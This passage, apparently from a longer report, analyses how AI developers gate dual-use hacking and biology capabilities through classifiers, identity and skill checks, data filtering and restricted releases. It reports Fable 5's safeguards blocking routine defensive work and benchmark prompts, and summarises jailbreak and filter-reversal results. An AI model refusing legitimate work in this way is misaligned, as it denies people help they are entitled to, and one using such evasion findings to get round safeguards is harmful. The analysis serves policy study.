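(1 − p) × B > p × H.

Anthropic writes that some tasks may be so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to cause harm. If one sender in 1,000 would cause harm, refusing is better once the added harm is more than 999 times the benefit to an honest sender. If one in a million would, the harm must be about a million times the benefit. Anthropic would allow other tasks even if most people who asked had bad aims, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high.

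The exact wording makes ability matter again. The passage about high-risk tasks refers to users who "could" use the answer to cause harm, whereas the passage about low-risk tasks refers to what most users "wanted". Anthropic may not have intended the difference, but on a literal reading, the one in 1,000 excludes malicious senders who couldn't use the answer to cause harm. The proportion would then rise as models took over more of the work, even if no more people had bad intentions.

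By considering everyone who might send a request, Claude can decline it while making clear that the person asking is probably harmless. This spares honest users from suspicion, but they still don't get an answer. The constitution is explicit about this for biological and chemical weapons, where Claude should withhold serious help even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research.

The method also depends on guessing correctly who is sending the requests. A company that builds a product on Claude can change the guess, for example by telling the model that its users are medical teams in intensive care. Claude should then be more willing to answer questions about medicines. This helps people who reach the model through an employer's product more than it helps a beginner who uses a general chatbot at home.

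### Claude Fable 5 and routine defensive work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A small group of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. This was milder than a refusal, but the user lost Fable 5's extra ability.

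Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The results against attackers were good. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests it tried about cyberattacks, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI made progress towards one in a short period.

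The margin also affected defenders. Security researchers complained in June that Fable 5 was blocking routine defensive work. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a similar block in Claude Code shortly before Fable 5's release. The error message said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy and linked to a verification form. Helton got approval for dual-use work a few days after applying. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says a block does not in itself indicate a violation, but a beginner who saw only the error message could easily think they had done something wrong.

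*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model also refused some test prompts from professional testers at several independent organisations, or passed them to Opus 4.8, so the testers couldn't fully evaluate it. On one test, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken one must be lower. But the rate for any one group of users could be very different from the average. Suppose that 2% of sessions involve security or biology work and the safeguards fire in 90% of those, so that specialists lose Fable 5's help. If the safeguards fire in 1% of the other sessions, the overall rate would still be under 3%.

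In its statement of 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it had expected blocks on harmless work to frustrate users, and had accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. It promised to reduce them. The same month, it apologised for a different safeguard, which had limited Fable 5's help with research on advanced language models without telling the user. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that those limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it decided to make them visible. A visible block at least lets a legitimate user look for help elsewhere.

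By then, another dispute had moved the boundary in the opposite direction. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

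Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. It described the work as routine defence but still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's findings are right, the classifier took help away from legitimate users while denying attackers little they couldn't get from another model. The government and Anthropic may have been more concerned about what the same weakness might later make possible.

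### The pause in general releases

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a broad classifier rather than delay the model. It explained in August that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have held the release back by weeks or months. But on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

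Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause, which Eadicicco (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, had already pushed back some launches. Amodei's essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the training delay was meant to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and human values.

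In the quoted statement, Amodei doesn't specify the standard or how far short the classifiers fell, so they may have missed too many harmful requests, blocked too many harmless ones, or both. The inequality above suggests why a classifier that was good enough for one model may not be for the next. A more capable model increases H, the harm that each false acceptance can add, and so justifies a lower threshold. If the classifier doesn't improve, lowering the threshold means refusing more legitimate users, and at some point the developer may prefer not to release the model at all.

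The pause also affects how much the model's own judgement can achieve. Anthropic tells Claude in the constitution that it needn't be the last line of defence, because other safeguards exist. The classifiers are among those safeguards, so if they are too weak, giving people the benefit of the doubt becomes riskier.

### Overlap in what people write

Anyone who proposes intent gating as the answer to overlapping abilities can point out that a perfect reading of purpose would admit every honest beginner and stop every malicious expert. No one has such a reading. A classifier sees text, and the text of legitimate and malicious requests can overlap as much as the senders' skills do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a request can reveal:

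odds that the sender is malicious after reading the request = odds before × (chance that a malicious user would write it ÷ chance that a legitimate user would).

If a volunteer maintainer and a criminal would be equally likely to send the same request for working exploit code, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. More training can't help a classifier whose only input is that text. Attackers can also learn which phrases get answers and copy them, which pushes the ratio towards 1 over time. Typing a good reason takes both groups the same few seconds, so stated intent fails Spence's condition.

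The best reply is that a company can judge a series of requests instead of a single message. Someone planning an attack has to work towards it, and their requests together can reveal a target or a plan that no single request would. A record of legitimate work is also hard to fake. A maintainer builds up months of repairs through their ordinary work, whereas an attacker would have to do the same work just to create the record. Conduct therefore meets Spence's condition much better than words do. The accounts that Guru and colleagues studied support this, since the most dangerous users stood out by how they organised the model's work.

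Weak evidence from several requests can also add up if the requests are independent. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that a particular kind of request is twice as likely to come from a malicious user as from a legitimate one. Then 14 independent requests of that kind would make it more likely than not that the user was malicious. If the request were only 10% more likely to come from a malicious user, it would take 97. In practice the requests aren't independent. A security researcher who sends one such request will probably send many, so a system that treated each of them as fresh evidence would end up suspecting legitimate users because of their profession.

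A company can study conduct only if it keeps records. Anthropic requires data from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater ability to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. It deletes the data after that in almost all cases. A patient attacker could therefore spread a project over several months, and investigators might see only part of it at once. Others could divide the work among several accounts or buy an account with a clean history. Someone who already has most of the skill they need may need only one answer, which leaves almost no pattern to detect.

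Honest beginners have no record yet to show that they are honest. If a company treated an empty record as neutral, a banned attacker could return with a new account, unless an identity check linked it to the old one. Treating an empty record as suspicious would shut out a student who signed up that morning to learn how to protect a server.

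## Limiting capabilities and asking users to prove skill

A developer that can't tell what a user intends can base its safeguards on ability instead. This approach, called capability gating, covers two very different policies. The developer can limit the model, by leaving out dangerous knowledge or keeping the strongest version from the public, or it can leave the model as it is and ask users to prove that they are experts. Limiting the model requires no judgement about the user, but it denies help to legitimate experts along with everyone else. Asking for proof of skill gives those experts access but turns away legitimate beginners.

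### Removing dangerous knowledge

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from a large collection of text. A developer can filter dangerous subjects out of that text before pretraining, or use unlearning, which adjusts the trained model so that it performs badly on those subjects. If the model really lacks the knowledge, the safeguard doesn't depend on attackers' lack of skill, because even a skilled attacker can't extract what isn't there.

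Unlearning has not achieved this. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "concept bleeding", in which an adjustment that damages hazardous science tends to damage harmless science too, because the two share vocabulary and reasoning. The knowledge is also easy to bring back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples.

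Filtering the training data holds up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models and kept text on dual-use biology out of some of them. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it along with a question. Filtering therefore hinders people who already have the right documents less than people who don't.

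Reversing a data filter can remain cheap even if the cost rises tenfold. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were available. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. When they withheld viral proteins from training, performance on viral proteins fell, more so in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Further training on the withheld proteins restored the performance for under $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. These tests measure how well a model predicts features of proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how such scores translate into danger.

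Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. They add that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. For an open-weight model, filtering therefore relies partly on users lacking that skill, and it becomes less effective as AI agents learn to do technical work for them.

Other experiments suggest that developers could make removal much harder to reverse. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology, by filtering out individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents filtered, it was only as bad as one trained with about one-thirtieth. Glarou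 and Jaggi (November 2026) went further in *DETER*, alternating normal training with steps that made the model worse at medicine. Bringing the knowledge back then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. They tested a model with a billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, and medical knowledge may behave differently from knowledge of weapons.

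The medical experiments also show that filtering harms legitimate users, because a doctor using the filtered model would get no better help than a poisoner. After filtering, Rathi and Radford's model scored no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and an AI judge rated its answers to everyday health questions as ten times less correct.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a way around this. They build a model with a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then switch the module off for most users and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. In a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity,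 nuclear physics and a rare programming language, switching a module off removed about as much ability as filtering the training data would have. This took one training run, whereas separate filtered models would have needed five. The method resisted a small amount of fine-tuning, but Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped adversary would recover some of the ability.

Modules let a developer withhold knowledge from some users without withholding it from everyone, but the developer then has to decide which users should get which module. Limiting the model was supposed to avoid the need for such judgements about users.

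### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Developers can also keep an entire model from the public, at least temporarily. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), first published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped eventually to release models of the same class with better safeguards.

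Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give defenders time to repair the flaws first. Willison (2026), writing from outside the company, took the same view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

An independent researcher with 20 years' experience generally had no more access to Mythos Preview than a beginner, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. Beginners could still benefit by installing updates that repair flaws the model found, but they have to install them quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

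Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as the public, safeguarded counterpart of Mythos 5. Later versions follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with Mythos open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted for security or life-science work. On one test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely lowered performance there. They presumably lower it far more in hacking, where Anthropic reports scores only for Mythos.

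This restricts legitimate users less than withholding the whole model, but it is a weaker protection. Fable 5.2 still has the hacking ability, and a successful jailbreak could release it, whereas no jailbreak can extract knowledge that a model never learned. In April, Anthropic disclosed that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had experimented with ways to selectively weaken the model's hacking skills. It published no figure for the effect, and it still added classifiers and opened a verification programme for professionals whose work the classifiers would hinder.

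By August, Anthropic was also offering some of Mythos's capabilities without letting users instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a model is most dangerous when users can access it directly and steer it. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can instead have Mythos scan their code. They receive a list of flaws, with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested repair for each, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Other companies are building Mythos into security products in the same way.

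This form of access suits beginners better than most, because an administrator who can't write an exploit can still use a suggested repair. But it requires an Enterprise plan, which excludes many small organisations. A list of flaws can also help attackers. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, but a criminal with an account could submit stolen code. Withholding the exploit would stop only criminals who can't write one or get one from another model.

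### Matching capabilities to defenders

A June 2025 proposal sets out a more general policy, called differential access, for models that are good at hacking. The idea is to control who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The riskier the capability, the narrower the range of defenders who may use it.

| Approach | Risk of the capability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
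| Promote access | Lower | Everyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium to high | Vetted defenders, in tiers |
| Deny by default | Highest, such as a system that gives poorly resourced hackers the power of a state | A few closely monitored defenders, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments |

To choose a row, the developer first measures the model's hacking ability. The suggested scale, used by AISI, runs from no ability, through apprentice and expert, to a well-resourced state. If a model reaches level 2 in one area and level 5 in another, the developer should plan for level 5. The proposal uses ability as a proxy for risk because estimating actual harm would require knowing how quickly attackers and defenders would each adopt the model.

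The developer then ranks defenders by how much others depend on them and by how securely and effectively they could use the model. Makers of operating systems rank high on both. Power and water companies are just as important but often have few security staff, so they need support as well as access. Independent security researchers matter less individually, but they can quickly apply the model to widely used software.

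Maturity is partly a matter of skill, but the proposal includes it for practical reasons. Access is harder to steal from a well-run organisation, which is also more likely to use that access to find and repair flaws. Neither reason assumes that skilled people are morally better. Mythos Preview's release was close to the bottom row, and Anthropic's later tiers are closer to the middle row.

Small businesses and the general public get access last under this policy. According to the proposal, this could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and attackers could steal or build a powerful model while most defenders are still waiting for theirs. The proposal suggests favouring suppliers whose work protects many customers. It also suggests that the organisation controlling the strongest model run attack tests for others, so that a hospital, for example, gets the results without having access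 to the model. Both measures help legitimate beginners without requiring them to become experts, but a beginner whose software no supplier maintains gets no help.

### Evidence of skill in Anthropic's Red Team tier

Capability gating can also mean asking users to show ability. The Red Team tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which covers authorised attacks on computer systems, already does this. The evidence Anthropic accepts from private organisations depends on the kind of applicant.

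| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Established testing firm | Any one of: a recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; authority to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an association of security teams; or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm | All of: registration for at least a year; public information about its testing services; two testers with offensive security certificates; and a recent redacted report, statement of work or client reference |
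| A company's own red team | Certificates, public research or talks, or a redacted test report, together with proof of the company's security programme and confirmation that someone with authority approves each test |

The evidence is meant to confirm that an organisation does the work it claims to do, and it works well for that. Anyone can register a company and call it a penetration-testing firm, but a firm that has never tested anything will struggle to produce a client reference. Anthropic asks for sources it can look up independently, such as a certification directory, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. It still wants background checks, because it doesn't treat the certificates as proof of good intentions. Meeting the requirements in the table doesn't guarantee approval.

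The tier is also easier on beginners than requiring every user to be certified. A smaller firm needs two certified testers, so a trainee on the approved team could use the model without a certificate. But a beginner working alone can't apply, even with certificates.

### When a credential is evidence of purpose

Other developers may treat a skill certificate as a sign of good character. This is justified only if legitimate users hold the certificate more often than malicious users do. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone holds it multiplies the odds that they are malicious by the share of malicious users who hold it, divided by the share of legitimate users who do.

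This example uses the same million users as before, 100 of them malicious, and its percentages are all invented. Among legitimate users, 60% are beginners, and none of them holds a certificate. The other 40% are experienced, and three-quarters of them hold one, so 30% of all legitimate users are certified. The table compares a case in which 3% of malicious users hold the certificate with one in which 30% do.

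| | 3% of malicious users hold it | 30% of malicious users hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users admitted | about 300,000 | about 300,000 |
| Malicious users admitted | 3 | 30 |
| Malicious share of those admitted | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Legitimate beginners refused | about 600,000 | about 600,000 |
| Experienced legitimate users refused | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Legitimate users refused for each malicious user stopped | about 7,200 | about 10,000 |

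If 30% of legitimate users and 3% of malicious users hold the certificate, a holder is about a tenth as likely to be malicious as the average user. If 30% of both groups hold it, holding it is no evidence of a user's purpose. The developer would then do equally well to admit 30% of users by lottery, which would give beginners a chance of access. The certificate requirement excludes the same number of beginners whether 3% or 30% of malicious users hold the certificate, because that number depends only on how many beginners lack it.

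Even in the favourable case, lacking the certificate is weak evidence of malicious intent. Of the roughly 700,000 users without one, 97 are malicious, or about 1 in 7,200, compared with 1 in 10,000 among all users. This small difference doesn't justify refusing a beginner on suspicion, though a developer may have other good reasons to refuse everyone without a certificate.

The favourable figures can also mislead readers about why the certificate works. Suppose that malicious experts hold it as often as legitimate experts do, at 75%, but that only 4% of malicious users are experts. Then 3% of malicious users hold it, as in the first column. The certificate is stopping novices, and doesn't distinguish legitimate experts from malicious ones, so it works only while most malicious users are unskilled. If 40% of malicious users were experts, as among legitimate users, 30% would hold the certificate,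 as in the second column.

AI assistance doesn't necessarily move a certificate towards the second column, because a novice who can break into a system with a model's help still can't pass a supervised exam that forbids such help. A certificate may therefore keep out malicious novices long after they stop needing the skill it measures, but it will also keep out legitimate novices.

No developer has published the real shares. The skill requirement probably works better for Anthropic's Red Team tier than the table suggests, because the applicants are organisations and most beginners don't need that tier. But a developer would need to know the shares before extending the requirement to everyone who asks a question about security, and the shares would be hard to measure with a survey because criminals have little reason to respond.

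### What a public record adds

Some of the evidence that Anthropic accepts indicates a user's purpose better than an exam result does. A CVE credit is evidence of conduct as well as skill, because it usually means that someone found a flaw and disclosed it when they could have kept it for an attack. The same person may still keep other flaws secret, but a criminal who wanted the credit would have to disclose a flaw they could have used.

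A public record also gives its owner something to lose. In the earlier calculation, misuse under one's own name had an expected cost of qL, where q is the chance that someone traces it and L is the resulting loss. If q is 2%, a testing firm whose clients' trust is worth $5 million risks an expected $100,000 by misusing the model, while a company set up last month for $2,000, with no clients, risks $40. The two may employ equally good hackers, but misuse costs the established firm much more because of its reputation, which meets Spence's condition. Anthropic's requirement that a smaller firm should have been registered for at least a year can be understood partly as a way to make a disposable company slower to replace.

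The deterrent depends on q as much as on L. If nobody examines what a firm does with the model, the firm's reputation is never at risk. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer suspends suspicious users, then warns and bans them, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Such a report could hurt a firm that depends on its reputation more than the ban would. The threat to a firm's reputation is also a weaker deterrent for people whose own reputation isn't at stake. An employee who plans to leave may care little about the firm's reputation, and a state that set up the firm as a front can accept the loss.

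People can have something to lose without being experts. A volunteer who has maintained a small program under their own name for five years could lose its users' trust, even if they know little about security. A school's computer administrator could lose their job. A developer that wants to deter misuse could ask about such ties directly, which could let in some beginners whom a certificate requirement would exclude. A student with no job and no project would still have very few ties to show.

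## How the three approaches treat the same eight users

A student with few ties to show may do badly under one kind of gate and well under another. The table compares how eight invented users, five legitimate and three malicious, fare under an identity gate, an intent gate and a requirement to prove skill. The identity column is based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's hacking programmes, and on OpenAI's biology programme for the two users who ask about biology. The intent column is based on an ordinary, unverified Claude account. The skill column is based on a hypothetical developer that admits anyone with a certificate or a public record of expertise and checks nothing else, which no company does. There is no column for removing an ability from the model, because that policy treats all eight users alike.

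R marks an outcome that follows from published rules, though no company guarantees approval. J marks a judgement, made because nobody has published results for such users.

| User and request | Identity gate | Intent gate | Proof of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security student who wants an exploit for a practice server | Defensive tier at most, which doesn't cover writing exploits (R) | Blocked by default (R) | Refused (J) |
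| Untrained hospital administrator checking whether a new flaw affects a server | Admitted through the hospital (R) | Gets help with alerts and updates, but tests of the flaw may be blocked (R) | Refused (J) |
| Certified freelance penetration tester who needs an exploit for a client's test | Defensive tier at most (R) | Blocked by default (R) | Admitted (J) |
| University virologist planning a vaccine experiment | Admitted if the university applies (R) | Often blocked (R, as of August 2026) | Admitted (J) |
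| Independent researcher without an acceptable identity document who is confirming a flaw | Refused (R) | May be blocked, like anyone else (R) | Admitted on a public record (J) |
| Untrained extremist who wants a biological weapon | Refused for lack of an institution (R) | Probably blocked (J) | Refused (J) |
| Skilled criminal who wants an exploit for stolen code | Defensive tier, or more with a bought account (J) | Blocked if the request is blunt, may pass if it resembles a repair (J) | Admitted (J) |
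| Vetted insider on a testing team who turns malicious | Admitted (J) | Mostly passes (J) | Admitted (J) |

The most surprising result is probably that the identity gate excludes the freelance tester. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for its offensive-work tier, whatever certificates they hold, but an uncertified trainee on an approved team can use it. The companies presumably trust employers to supervise their staff, and a freelancer has no one in that role.

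The hospital administrator does better despite having no qualifications. Anthropic recommends its defensive tier for most operators of critical infrastructure, and nobody at the hospital has to pass an exam. OpenAI requires individuals to use a form of account protection that it doesn't offer on employer-managed accounts, so the administrator may have to persuade the hospital to apply. According to *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI's form for requesting subsidised access, applying doesn't guarantee funding or a particular timeline.

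The student could try to get access through a university, since universities can also apply to Anthropic. But Anthropic designed its Red Team tier for testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive security, and it advises approved organisations not to give access to people outside security-related work. A student on a security course might or might not count as doing such work.

The independent researcher may be as skilled as the tester and still fail at the first step. Anthropic requires a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and doesn't accept photocopies. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and tells people whose accounts are excluded that it can't approve them. When it assesses organisations, Anthropic also considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the access or compels its holder to hand it over. A government might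 well force a researcher to share an account, and the researcher can't disprove that risk. An intent gate suits this researcher better, because a classifier that reads only the request doesn't check identity documents.

OpenAI's biology programme excludes the extremist because they don't belong to an institution. The same person might get the defensive hacking tier with a valid passport and a believable account of security work. OpenAI bans dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent, but it can't enforce that ban against a user who hides their intent and never visibly acts on it. Anthropic's defensive tier also includes a very capable model, Mythos, which the current rules make available in every tier to approved individuals as well as organisations.

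The proof-of-skill approach admits three of the five legitimate users and two of the three malicious ones. The eight users are invented, and a different set would give different fractions.

### Combining gates

No single column admits all five legitimate users and stops all three malicious ones, so a developer may want to require more than one check. Suppose two checks each stop 90% of malicious users and their errors are independent. A tenth of malicious users pass the first check and a tenth of those pass the second, so the two together stop 99%. But if each check also refuses 10% of legitimate users, only 81% (0.9 × 0.9) pass both, and false refusals rise to 19%.

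With a million users, 100 of them malicious, adding the second gate stops nine more malicious users and refuses about 90,000 more legitimate ones.

Errors are seldom independent. Let p be the share of malicious users who pass each gate, and let ρ be the correlation between the two gates' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both gates make exactly the same mistakes. The share who pass both is

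p² + ρp(1 − p).

The same correction applies to false refusals. With p at 10% for both kinds of error, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Malicious users stopped | Legitimate users refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

The correlation between the gates' errors can differ between the two groups. In the worst case for the developer, the errors match perfectly among malicious users and are independent among legitimate ones. The second gate then refuses another 9% of legitimate users and stops no additional malicious users.

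The skilled insider is the main reason to expect correlated errors among malicious users. An insider at a testing firm can pass the identity check because of the job, has certificates from work experience, and makes requests for exploits that look like normal work. Suppose 5% of malicious users are insiders who pass every gate, and each gate still stops 90% of malicious users overall. Two gates then stop 94.7%, and adding a third raises this to just under 95%. About 95% of the malicious users who pass two gates are insiders, so the developer would do better to monitor approved users than to add another entry requirement.

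A beginner without an institution is refused at each gate because of the same missing background. They have no employer to vouch for them and no certificate to show. They may also word a request clumsily and have no record of earlier work to explain it. Suppose 8% of legitimate users are in this position and fail every gate, and each gate refuses 10% of legitimate users overall. Two gates then refuse about 12%, instead of the 19% they would refuse if the refusals were independent. Other users are refused less often as a result, but two-thirds of the people refused are beginners who could not pass either gate.

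A developer could instead admit anyone who passes at least one gate. If the gates' errors are independent, false refusals would fall to 1%, but 19% of malicious users would get in. Carter and Butchello use a mild version of this approach when they accept a reasonable explanation in place of a publication record, which helps people whose evidence is unusual. The approach suits low-risk tools best, because an attacker has to pass only the weaker gate.

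In practice, companies mostly combine requirements. An individual who wants OpenAI's Blue tier must have a paid plan, set up two secure sign-in methods including a hardware key, pass an identity check and then be approved. If each of these four steps independently lost 5% of legitimate applicants, about 19% would drop out before asking the model anything. OpenAI says blocks can still occur after approval, even in the Red tier.

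### Open-weight models outside every gate

All eight users can also download an open-weight model without anyone checking their passport or certificates or seeing what they ask. As with downloadable biological tools, the developer can't take the model back or keep its safeguards in place. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that this openness also benefits legitimate users, who can run the model privately and adapt it without fear that a company will change or discontinue it.

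Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, presents this as an advantage. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them. Several of the legitimate users whom the gates refuse belong to these groups.

How useful the alternative is depends on how good the open-weight models are. The most recent general measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its developer released the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had stronger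 private models earlier, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than these figures show.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking in October. In the summer, AISI had put the lag of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from tests of separate skills, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

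These estimates don't establish a trend towards zero, because the two organisations used different tests, which can produce quite different results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may better reflect the lag on unfamiliar work.

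A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when it came out, but it scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). GLM-5.3 is stronger, but it completed only three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

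Anthropic's researchers saw GLM-5.3 as the development they had feared when they restricted Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both models as strong at building complete exploits without human help. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restricted access is safer, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of earlier open-weight models.

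A gate on a closed model prevents only the harm that an attacker couldn't do with the best alternative. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 2% chance of success without AI, 12% with an open-weight model and 20% with the best closed one. A gate stops 90 of them from using the closed model. If no open-weight model existed, the gate would prevent 90 × 18%, or about 16 successful attacks. Because the 90 can switch to the open-weight model, it prevents 90 × 8%, or about seven. If open-weight models caught up with that closed model, the gate would prevent none, though a gate on a newer, better closed model could still prevent some.

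The alternative also reduces the harm of refusing legitimate users, but not equally. The freelance tester and the independent researcher can both install an open-weight model, and the researcher gains most because they can't get access through any identity check. Cost is unlikely to deter either of them. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it compared. The hospital administrator might not know which model to choose, or might not be allowed to run one on the hospital's network, a restriction a criminal doesn't have to obey. Hosted services and simpler software can help the administrator, though someone still has to set them up safely.

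These results are about hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. So they can't show how far open-weight models would replace a closed one for the virologist or the extremist.

### Delay and deterrence

People who defend gates can reply that a delay is useful even if every ability eventually becomes public. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models first. Fasano and colleagues report that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models.

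If defenders fixed 15% of the remaining flaws each month, a rate invented for illustration, a three-month delay would let them fix about 39% and a six-month delay about 62%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. At the same rate, defenders would fix about 7% of the flaws in two weeks. Z.ai set the length of that delay itself. Governments could try to impose longer ones, but Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

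Finding flaws early doesn't protect users until they install the fixes, and publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

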